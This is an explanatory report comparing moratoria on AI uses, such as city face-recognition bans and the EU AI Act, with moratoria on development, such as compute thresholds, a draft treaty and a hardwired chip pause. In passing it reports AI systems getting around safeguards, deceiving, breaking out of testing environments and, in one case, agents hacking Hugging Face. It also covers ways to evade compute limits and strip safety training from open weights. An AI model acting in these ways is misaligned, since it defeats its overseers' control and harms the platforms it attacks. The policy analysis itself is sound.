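# Moratoria on uses of AI and moratoria on its development: how they differ and what carries over

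## What is the difference between pausing a use of AI and pausing its development?

A moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) is a temporary halt to a use of AI, such as police matching the faces of passers-by against a database, or to the work of making AI more capable. The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) has called for restraint on both, five years apart.

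In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), an OHCHR report to the UN Human Rights Council (A/HRC/48/31), Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, recommended that states "impose moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems" wherever the risk to human rights is high, "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place". She also asked for "a moratorium on the use of remote biometric recognition technologies in public spaces". These technologies, also called remote biometric identification, identify people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, either live or from recordings. This moratorium would last at least until the responsible authorities could prove that they follow privacy and data protection rules and that the technology neither makes serious errors nor discriminates. States would also have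 to carry out recommendations from an earlier OHCHR report.

Her successor, Volker Türk, sent an open letter to countries and AI developers on 14 September 2026, according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). He asked companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement in their work on frontier models, as a precaution, until researchers have made it safe, according to the news agency ANI's paraphrase in The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, with people doing less and less of the work. In the most extreme case, AI autonomously builds new and improved versions of itself, as Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* describes. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

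Under Bachelet's moratorium, a laboratory could still develop a better face-matching model, as long as nobody ran it in a public square. Türk's limit would slow the arrival of new models but leave every existing face-matching system running. He asked for less than a halt, since a company can limit a practice and still continue it. Neither request is legally binding.

Pauses on use and pauses on development both end when a condition is met, but the condition is easier to check for a pause on use. A police force can measure how often its face-matching system makes mistakes, and for whom. It is much less clear what result would complete the research needed to make recursive self-improvement safe, or who would announce it.

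### Moratorium, ban and pacing

A use moratorium temporarily stops specified parties from using AI for a specified purpose, whichever model they use. A development moratorium temporarily stops work on more capable AI models, usually by limiting training, research or chips. Pacing slows development without stopping it. Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no planned end. Bachelet made this distinction when she called for a ban on applications that nobody can operate in compliance with human rights law, and moratoriums on risky ones that safeguards might yet make acceptable.

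A worry particular to halting development is that anyone who continues in secret may gain a lead that the others cannot close. Three terms help describe this problem. Verification is how parties to a rule check that the others keep it. A breakout occurs when one party to an agreement resumes halted development, secretly or openly. The response window is the time left to act after a breakout is detected and before it becomes decisive.

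In American politics, "AI moratorium" often refers to a pause on regulating AI rather than on using or developing it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and in July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Such a measure would do the reverse of a use moratorium, because it would allow uses of AI that states had restricted.

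### The stages at which a halt can fall

An AI system comes about in roughly seven stages, and somebody has restricted, or proposed to restrict, each of them.

AI development begins with chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The nearest thing to a moratorium at this stage is an export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. It has revised the terms several times and has set no end date.

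Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. A pause at this stage is an imprecise way to limit AI development, because the same buildings can train new models, run old ones for customers and store unrelated files. It also does not affect data centres already on the grid.

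Development also includes research, the search for better designs and training methods, much of it through small experiments. The Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would extend to this stage. Its signatories want a halt to the development of AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. Because they specify a result and no particular method, the halt would cover a discovery that needed little hardware as well as a giant training run.

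Training turns a design into a working model. The developer feeds the model data and adjusts its internal numerical settings, of which a large model has billions, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and is a rough measure of a model's scale. The Future of Life Institute's earlier letter, from March 2023, proposed a moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month.

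In internal deployment, a developer uses a model inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments, before releasing it or sometimes without ever releasing it. Türk's request largely concerns this stage, since a laboratory can't have a model build its successor without using that model internally. Developers also test models at this stage, and Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) mentions announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken out of testing environments.

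Release gives outsiders access, whether by sale, by subscription or by publishing the model's files for anyone to download. Bachelet's moratorium on sales belongs to this stage. So does an older proposal for a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technologies. OHCHR recalls in a footnote that both the High Commissioner and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression had called for one.

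Use is the last stage, and the proposed halt to remote biometric recognition in public spaces applies there. OHCHR repeated its call for that halt a year later and extended it to the sale and use of surveillance technologies for hacking, according to Biometric Update's *UN human rights office warns biometrics and digital ID among surveillance tools*.

Bachelet recommended that states and companies assess the human rights effects of the systems they "design, develop, deploy, sell, obtain or operate". An assessment lets the work continue unless it finds a harm that nobody can mitigate, and she proposed moratoriums only on sale and use. OHCHR returned to the full life cycle in a report of 18 June 2026, which the University of Padova Human Rights Centre describes as a study of states' obligations under international human rights law at every stage.

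### The harms that each kind addresses

The case for suspending a use of AI starts with the harm that a system already in operation can do to people. Bachelet's report describes forecasting tools that use arrest records, crime statistics and records of past interventions to tell police where crime is likely and who is likely to commit it. If officers have watched some minorities more closely than others, the records contain that imbalance, the forecasts repeat it, and officers return to the same neighbourhoods. The forecasts are only probabilities, but they can lead to searches, questioning and arrests. Often nobody can explain to the person affected how the software reached its result.

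Even a small error rate can do harm when a system scans many people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a face-matching system at a railway station wrongly flags one passenger in a thousand. With 100,000 passengers a day, it would raise a hundred false alarms daily. Better accuracy would reduce this harm, but the state could still use a perfectly accurate system to identify who attended a demonstration or a place of worship. That is why Bachelet wanted authorities to prove that they respect privacy as well as that their equipment is accurate. She also said, as quoted in UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021), that legal requirements on the use of AI should be stricter when the risk to human rights is greater. On that principle, a state could suspend the use of face-matching software to watch crowds while still allowing people to unlock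 their phones with the same software.

Advocates of a halt on development worry about other harms, chiefly loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Loss of control means an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it. Türk's letter concerns agents, which are systems that turn a goal into a series of actions with little or no human supervision. He wrote that recent events had shown advanced systems getting around safeguards, using deception and pursuing objectives in ways their developers had not foreseen. According to GDN Online, a spokesperson for his office gave the example of a swarm of OpenAI agents that in July 2026 hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. She said this suggested that frontier capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards.

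Models broke out of testing environments, which matters when choosing between a moratorium on uses and one on development. No police force, bank or hospital had used the models for a forbidden purpose, so a rule about customers' uses would not have applied.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in June 2026 of catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. A moratorium on use is unlikely to deter someone who means to commit mass murder, because that person already faces the heaviest penalties that a legal system has. The absence of a model able to help could change the person's plan, and that depends on developers.

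The likelihood of such catastrophes remains in dispute. AFP reported that an Anthropic employee who spoke out in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. This is one insider's judgement, unsupported by measurement. Several members of the UN's scientific panel warned that month against apocalyptic language from people in the industry. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She wanted investment in the science, to separate what researchers know from what they do not. Evidence of discrimination and surveillance is more ordinary, since these harms have victims and records. Türk refused to rank the two sets of harms. He said of the present ones that "AI harms are not hypothetical",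 and his letter covers documented discrimination and the erosion of privacy alongside runaway agents.

### Public calls for a development moratorium since 2023

The letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause. Thousands signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that he wanted to alert the public and to gain time to understand the systems and build national and international rules for them. He added that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but an unexpected acceleration in AI had changed his mind. No pause followed, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, wrote in its *Statement* (2026), "It was not heeded."

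In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding limits for AI, with an independent body to enforce them. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that no such agreement existed four months before the deadline.

The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. It set two conditions instead of a fixed time period. Lifeboat Foundation's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* gives these as broad scientific consensus that such systems can be made safely, and public support for the way it is done. The signatories were unusually mixed. Euronews (2025) names the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Virgin founder Richard Branson, and Susan Rice,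 a former US national security adviser, also signed. More than 700 people had signed by its release, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted over 50,000.

People disagreed on what to call the proposed halt. The Lifeboat Foundation's headline used "prohibition", while the Center for AI Safety wrote of a "superintelligence moratorium". Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. By the definitions above, the halt is a moratorium because it would end once its conditions were met. But Russell's point has some merit, since the halt would work as a ban if nobody could ever meet the conditions, and would resemble the safety test for a new medicine if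 developers could meet them soon.

The companies' position shifted in 2026. In June Anthropic warned of the risks of recursive self-improvement and, according to the Future of Life Institute, urged developers to consider slowing down or pausing. In July employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this will speed up progress. Mowshowitz's headline describes their request as one for "being able to" pace the frontier, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

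Several public statements about AI came within days of one another in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of continued progress at a speed that leaves time for safeguards. Global Issues reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with his proposal, which includes outside evaluation, coordination among companies and cooperation among governments. In his letter of 14 September, Türk welcomed the essay and called industry self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient".

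That month, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further than Amodei, who had proposed pacing, and Türk, who had proposed a limit on one method. They called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Such a moratorium could cover more than training, because frontier models pass through every stage from research to use. The wording of the rule would determine which stages should stop.

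## What does each kind of rule forbid, and whom does it bind?

In 2019 San Francisco barred its own departments from using face recognition. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) requires departments to get the Board's approval for a policy on how they will use other surveillance tools, such as licence-plate readers or gunshot detectors, but no policy can make face recognition lawful. Section 19B.2(d) forbids any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition or any information obtained from it.

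These verbs cover more than use. A police inspector who never runs a search still breaks the rule by keeping the software or by asking another agency for a match. If the department receives a match it didn't request, it stays within the law as long as it records this in its annual surveillance report.

The ordinance binds any "Department", which means any official, board, commission or other body of the city. The district attorney and the sheriff can be exempt when they investigate or prosecute. They must certify in writing that they need a specific technology, and either explain how the ordinance would obstruct their work or declare that the explanation itself would obstruct it. The police department has no comparable exemption. The ban also doesn't cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. It doesn't bind shops, landlords, federal agents or anyone else who doesn't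 work for the city.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors defined face recognition as any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person by the face. A smartphone that unlocks when its owner looks at it fits that definition, so a department would have broken the law just by owning one. The Board's *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (December 2019) allowed departments to acquire and keep the technology under certain conditions. Under the current Administrative Code, a department may possess a built-in face recognition feature if nobody can delete it, the department bought the product for other functions it needs, and staff never use the feature.

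The code now also limits the ban to face recognition on "City-issued" software, products or devices, and repeats the phrase in the part about information. Read literally, this wording means that a match from another agency's computer is no longer forbidden information. But a neighbouring subsection suggests otherwise, because it still excuses unrequested matches only if the department logs them, whatever system they came from. The new wording therefore makes it arguable whether the police may accept another force's results.

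### Portland's two ordinances

Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020. According to a city press release, its council voted unanimously for two ordinances, one for the city's own bureaus and one for private businesses.

The City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus* forbids city bureaus to "acquire, evaluate or use" the technology, even if it is a gift. A bureau may not direct an outside body to use it on the city's behalf, or knowingly let anyone use it on city property. The ordinance allows three uses. Staff may unlock their phones and tablets by face, use social media applications that detect faces automatically, and use software that finds faces in a recording to blur them before release. San Francisco's code does not allow staff to unlock city-issued devices by face.

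The word "evaluate" is the closest either city comes to restricting development, and it bars only the customer from trying out a product. A company in Portland may still design, train and sell face recognition software.

Portland's prohibitions last until the city adopts a comprehensive framework for data governance and privacy that settles how it will treat face recognition. The rule is therefore a moratorium, although the council called it a ban. San Francisco's rule is a ban in the strict sense because it has no planned end.

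The second ordinance, the City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, forbids individuals as well as companies to use face recognition in "places of public accommodation", meaning places or services that offer goods, lodging, amusement, transport and the like to the public. Private homes, genuine clubs and other distinctly private places are excluded. The ordinance still allows face recognition where another law requires it, for unlocking one's own or an employer's devices, and in social media applications that detect faces.

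The rule does not list customers' consent as an exception. The law firm Perkins Coie thought it unclear whether a business could use face recognition on people who had agreed to it. A hotel, for example, could not be sure whether it was allowed to offer guests check-in by face. The firm also thought it unclear whether the rule applied to websites open to the public.

One of Portland's two face recognition ordinances binds city bureaus. The other binds private entities, a term it defines to exclude all other public bodies. Federal agents, state police and county deputies can therefore use face recognition in a Portland shop without breaking either ordinance. Oregon law barred police only from using it to analyse body-camera recordings. The council knew that the ordinances left this gap and told two of its offices to work with the county, the schools and the transit agency TriMet, so that residents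 would not "develop a false sense of security".

### Live identification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, applies across 27 countries but forbids a narrower act. Article 5(1)(h) applies only when remote biometric identification is used in "real-time", in a publicly accessible space, and for law enforcement. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing mobile cameras with face recognition in a shopping mall to spot wanted people.

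The ban in Article 5(1)(h) no longer applies if one detail of that example changes. Police who search the mall's recordings the next day are not identifying anyone in real time. If the mall's owner runs the same cameras to catch known shoplifters, the purpose is private security, and the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) governs the owner's use of facial data. If the police use the cameras in a staff-only warehouse, the space is not publicly accessible. Other parts of the AI Act, or other laws, may still restrict each of these uses.

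The article also allows live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes, summarised by INNOQ, a software company that publishes a guide to the Act. The first is a targeted search for missing people or victims of abduction or trafficking. Police may also use it to prevent a threat to life or a terrorist attack. According to the text of *Article 5* reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threat to life must be "specific, substantial and imminent", whereas a terrorist threat need only be genuine and foreseeable. The third purpose is to find or identify a suspect in a serious crime, which must be listed in an annex to the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Terrorism is the first offence in that annex, according to INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*.

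These exceptions help explain why the article forbids only use. As WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out, companies may still sell live identification systems and put them into service. Police who may search a crowd for a kidnapped child need a working system before the child disappears, so somebody has to develop it, sell it and keep it accurate. The Act therefore relies on a continuing supply of the technology whose use it restricts.

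The Act also exempts research and development in general. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that developers make and use solely for scientific research, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text that the data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces. A developer in Paris could therefore train a better face-matching model and test it on stored photographs without falling under the Act's prohibitions, but a trial with police at a railway station would not be exempt.

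EU lawmakers chose this result. Recital 25 says the Act should respect freedom of science and "should not undermine research and development activity", and it applies the same reasoning to commercial research aimed at a product (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Springlex, 2024). A development moratorium would have to restrict much of the work that these provisions protect.

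The Act also does not apply to systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024).

### From a one-line pause to a draft treaty

The rule in the open letter of March 2023, which Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* quotes, forbade every laboratory in the world from training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Laboratories could still sell GPT-4, study it and build products with it.

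The letter's signatories did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". It could have meant a larger training run, higher test scores or a wider range of skills, and a model can exceed GPT-4 in one of these but not the others. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so a rival could not have worked out how large a training run was forbidden. Developers get test scores only after training a model, by which time they would already have done what the letter asked them not to do. This vagueness matters less than it would in a law, because the letter was an appeal to conscience.

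*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller text, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

Their draft sets rules for training runs according to total compute. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and must use approved methods. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit was low for the year they wrote it. By their figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Both models would stay in use, but nobody could train another on that scale.

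Limits on chips make the limits on training harder to break, especially the absolute one. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which training requires approval and monitoring, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it is forbidden.

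Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which most proposals for a compute limit do not. They would stop algorithmic work that advances general AI towards superintelligence and work that makes the treaty harder to verify. Self-driving cars and other specialised applications would be exempt. The researchers admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that it is unavoidable because AI can improve through better algorithms as well as more computing power.

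*The Closing Window* (2026) offers a similar plan with a more cautious purpose, which is to preserve governments' ability to restrain AI if they come to think it necessary. The plan would prohibit training above a compute threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that raises general capabilities or makes it easier to spread training across many sites. People could still run today's models, a process called inference, because the plan assumes that these models are not catastrophically dangerous.

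### The hardwired pause and other ways to draft a halt

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper proposing what they call a hardwired pause. For about ten years, it would halt the manufacture of chips capable of training frontier models but allow chips that can only run existing ones. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus.

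The plan relies on a difference between inference and training. During inference, data pass through a model whose internal settings stay fixed. Training also requires the chip to repeatedly work out how each setting contributed to an error and change the settings. Holliday said that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. In the most extreme design, the manufacturer builds one approved model's settings into the circuits, so the chip can't run any other model. Such chips already exist, according to the researchers' article in Mint, but few people want them while a new frontier model replaces the last one every few months. A pause would remove that disadvantage.

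Training chips already in data centres would remain after new inference-only chips were introduced, so the plan would require owners to register those chips, verify that nobody trains on them and phase them out as replacements arrive. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of the article, say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They would allow one exception, "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and open work.

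A chip that runs only approved models also gives governments some crude control over use. They could keep a model off the chips, but a designer cannot make a chip that detects what an approved model is being used for. The same general-purpose model can sort holiday photographs for one customer and pick protesters out of a crowd for another. San Francisco's ordinance can separate these uses because it specifies a function and a user.

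The first option in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to spend all of their computing power on running models for outside customers. This would rule out large training runs, small experiments and the use of models for in-house research, so nobody would have to define which runs are dangerous. The group regards this option as a stopgap until better measures are in place.

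A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would outlaw building additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece against the idea. If that description is right, a company could still train a stronger model in the data centres it already has.

All of these drafts, like Türk's limit on recursive self-improvement, would allow most existing uses to continue. Luisa Rodriguez points out in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today.

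### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Drafters of a development moratorium want to stop dangerous capabilities, but they limit training compute because they can calculate it in advance. Total training compute is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second, multiplied by the length of the run in seconds. An inspector can estimate all three before a model exists, but nobody can test a model's ability to design a pathogen until it has been trained. Frontier training also requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are much easier to detect than new ideas.

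Compute is only a proxy for capability, though, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen each year to a third of its previous level. The draft treaty's two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, which is about 3^4.2. If the trend continued, then in a little over four years developers could match the capability of a model trained today at the forbidden level while using too little compute to need approval.

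The decline is also uneven. According to the same literature, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty body could lower its thresholds on a schedule to match a steady trend, but it would get little warning of another such jump. These figures describe a period of open, well-funded research. The research restrictions are meant to slow the trend, but how far they would slow it is unknown.

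Developers can improve a model with little extra compute in the main training run. They can use post-training, which trains the finished model further to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools. They can also let the model use more compute on each answer. Scher and colleagues regard OpenAI's o-series models, which work this way, as an early sign that training compute may matter less. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats the ability to restrict training and the ability to restrict inference as separate capacities that authorities may need, and also considers limits on algorithmic progress. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* discusses limits on post-training and bans on autonomous AI research, with inspectors inside the companies checking compliance.

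A compute limit can also be too broad. A developer might use many operations on a weather model that could never deceive or attack anyone, and a rule that counted only operations would treat it like a frontier chatbot. Exemptions for specialised AI, such as those in the draft treaty, address this, but somebody then has to judge whether a model is specialised.

Use bans depend on proxies too. In Article 5(1)(h), the proxy for danger is live operation in a public place, although police could identify the same demonstrators by searching last week's recordings. But a "live" police search will mean the same thing in 2030 as in 2025, whereas a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will probably be much more capable by then.

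### Thousands of users and a handful of makers

The two kinds of rule differ greatly in how many parties they have to reach. A nationwide use ban would bind every police force and agency, and every shop too if it followed Portland's example. A development moratorium could start with a few laboratories and the companies that supply their computing power.

The supply chain for AI chips is especially narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins processors to memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Berkeley researchers note that ASML in turn depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors. A rule about manufacture could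 therefore work through a small number of companies.

The small number is misleading because it counts the makers of chips but leaves out their owners and AI researchers. Under the MIRI draft, anyone who kept more than 16 H100s together would have to move them to a monitored site, and cloud companies would have to let inspectors see what kind of work their customers' chips were doing. The research restrictions would apply to individuals. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but they would still outnumber the heads of the leading laboratories, and they can change jobs or countries.

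The two kinds of rule also differ in whose consent they require. San Francisco's supervisors could bind city departments by a vote, without Oakland's agreement, and the rule would protect people from San Francisco's police even if no other city adopted it. A development moratorium achieves little if one capable state stays out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they explain why the parties to the draft are states.

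A treaty would bind governments to one another, and each government would have to pass laws binding the laboratories, chip makers and researchers on its territory. The Berkeley researchers assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is doing so. Holliday allows that the United States could pause alone for a time, which might interest China in joining. Fithian thinks outsiders could slow down a superpower that openly refused, but would find it much harder to impose a pause than to agree on one.

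A government can also choose whom to bind by size. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. A moratorium could use the same test, which would exempt universities. But it would also miss a small firm that found a much more efficient training method, and it makes little sense for a military laboratory, which has no revenue.

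### Open weights and fine-tuning

Some developers publish a model's weights, the internal settings that training produces. This hardly affects how a use ban is worded. Portland's bureaus may not acquire face recognition "with or without the exchange of monies", which covers free downloads as well as purchases. A shop that scans its customers with a downloaded open model breaks the city's second ordinance, as it would with a commercial product.

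The effect of a development moratorium depends largely on whether it begins before a model is published. It can prevent the next model from being built, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have already copied. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an online essay, argues that anyone with access to open weights can remove a model's safety training at negligible cost, and that there is no known way to make published weights resist this. It concludes that governments should restrict the hardware instead.

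Hardware limits would still have to cover much more if the published model were itself dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control inference as well as training. *The Closing Window* says authorities would then have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run such a model. At that point a development rule starts to resemble a use rule, and authorities have far more people to supervise.

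Openly published models are contentious even in milder legislation. Some critics of the FRONTIER Act concede that it would not restrict such models, but object that a regulator could later change the thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks and also let everyone publish any model they like, whatever the government decides. He is right about the logic, but a legislature could reduce the critics' worry by fixing the thresholds in the statute. It would then have to pass a new law each time the technology changed.

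Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a further and usually much smaller round of training, makes it unclear which operations a compute limit should count. Suppose a hospital takes a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 10²⁰ FLOP to teach it to summarise medical notes. If the rule counts only the new operations, the hospital is far below every threshold in the MIRI draft, and so is someone who uses the same amount to teach the model to write malicious software. If the rule counts all the model's training operations, the hospital is over the strict limit before it begins. A drafter could set a separate limit for post-training, but the essay on open weights suggests that some of the most worrying changes would take too little compute to reach it.

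A use ban avoids the arithmetic because it applies however the model was made. It is harder to apply to models that can do many things. If a San Francisco department subscribed to a general AI assistant that could also match faces, it might have obtained face recognition without wanting it. The city's exception for built-in features could cover the purchase if the department first found in writing that it was not buying the assistant for face recognition and could not get it without that feature. The supervisors wrote the exception years before such assistants existed, but it is not limited to phones.

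### Secret programmes and falling thresholds

Neither kind of rule easily restricts a state's own secret work. A city cannot bind federal agencies, and the EU left national security out of the AI Act. A domestic halt on development that covered only commercial laboratories would let a military project continue. A treaty can close this gap on paper because it binds the government itself. Scher and colleagues warn that covert state projects and countries outside the agreement could defeat it.

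For now, the scale of training limits what a state could hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. He also says the whole of China has less hardware than OpenAI. An evader would have to divert a comparable number of chips from ordinary work and maintain a convincing cover story.

That protection weakens as training requires less computing power, because a limit lowered to match covers smaller and smaller owners. If the draft treaty's ceiling of 16 chips fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about five chips after one year and about one after two and a half. A university department or a start-up might own more than that. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor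 those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

*How to Catch a GPU* is more hopeful about chip tracking. An evader who needs fewer chips can more easily acquire them outside the agreement, but the paper finds no particular number at which tracking fails. Secret factories cannot yet make frontier AI chips, and governments could track manufacturing equipment as well as chips. This is reassuring about new supply, but less so about chips that universities and small firms already own.

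Developers could also get around a limit on the size of any one cluster by splitting a training run across several. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, or weights, on computers spread across continents and joined by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with frontier models, but if the methods improve, several owners who each stay within the limit could together carry out a run that none of them could do alone. A rule on total compute would still forbid that run, but an inspector visiting any one owner would find a lawful number of chips.

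The drafters can respond by lowering the limit again, which binds more owners, or by restricting the research that keeps making training cheaper, which binds people for what they study and publish. San Francisco faces no such choice, because its ordinance will bind the same departments however cheap face recognition software becomes.

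## How would anyone find out that the rule had been broken?

A forbidden use of AI can be harder to detect than a large forbidden training run. Nobody can tell by looking at a street camera whether software is matching the faces it records, and police can search for a face in an old photograph without any camera. Police in several American cities carried out forbidden face searches for years before the public learned of them. Large training runs take place inside guarded buildings, but they require thousands of chips, which somebody has to buy, house and supply with electricity.

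### Searches by way of other police forces

San Francisco's ban on face recognition took effect in 2019, and Austin, Texas, adopted one in June 2020. In May 2024, a Washington Post reporter revealed that officers in both cities had asked agencies that still had the software to run searches for them (MacMillan 2024).

San Francisco police had asked other agencies for at least five searches. In 2020 and 2021 two officers sought help from a fusion centre, an office through which state and local forces share intelligence, to identify robbery, assault and stabbing suspects. One of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City about a stabbing. No search returned a match. The department disclosed the five cases itself in 2023, two or three years after the searches, in the annual report on surveillance technology that it must submit to the Board of Supervisors. Secure Justice, a watchdog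 group, gave the report to MacMillan.

A duty to report reveals only what a department knows and will admit. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that police commonly used another method, sending neighbouring forces "be on the lookout" fliers with pictures of suspects. Those forces might then run the pictures through their own software without being asked. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". It would be hard to settle who is right, because there would be no record of a request.

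MacMillan learned of the Austin searches through public records requests and documents from confidential sources. Austin police received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. They emailed Leander at least six explicit requests between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results though it wasn't clear that anyone in Austin had asked. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers shared his name with each other. A forbidden search can take just two people and an email, and MacMillan might have found nothing if the officers had used the telephone instead.

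Criminal trials seldom reveal such searches. Police and prosecutors treat a face match as a lead rather than evidence, investigators rarely mention it in their reports, and in most places prosecutors need not tell the defendant about it. In September 2020, however, the San Francisco Chronicle connected a search to a prosecution. Police had charged a man with illegally firing a gun after the regional fusion centre identified him by his face. The police said they had not asked for the search and had identified him by other means.

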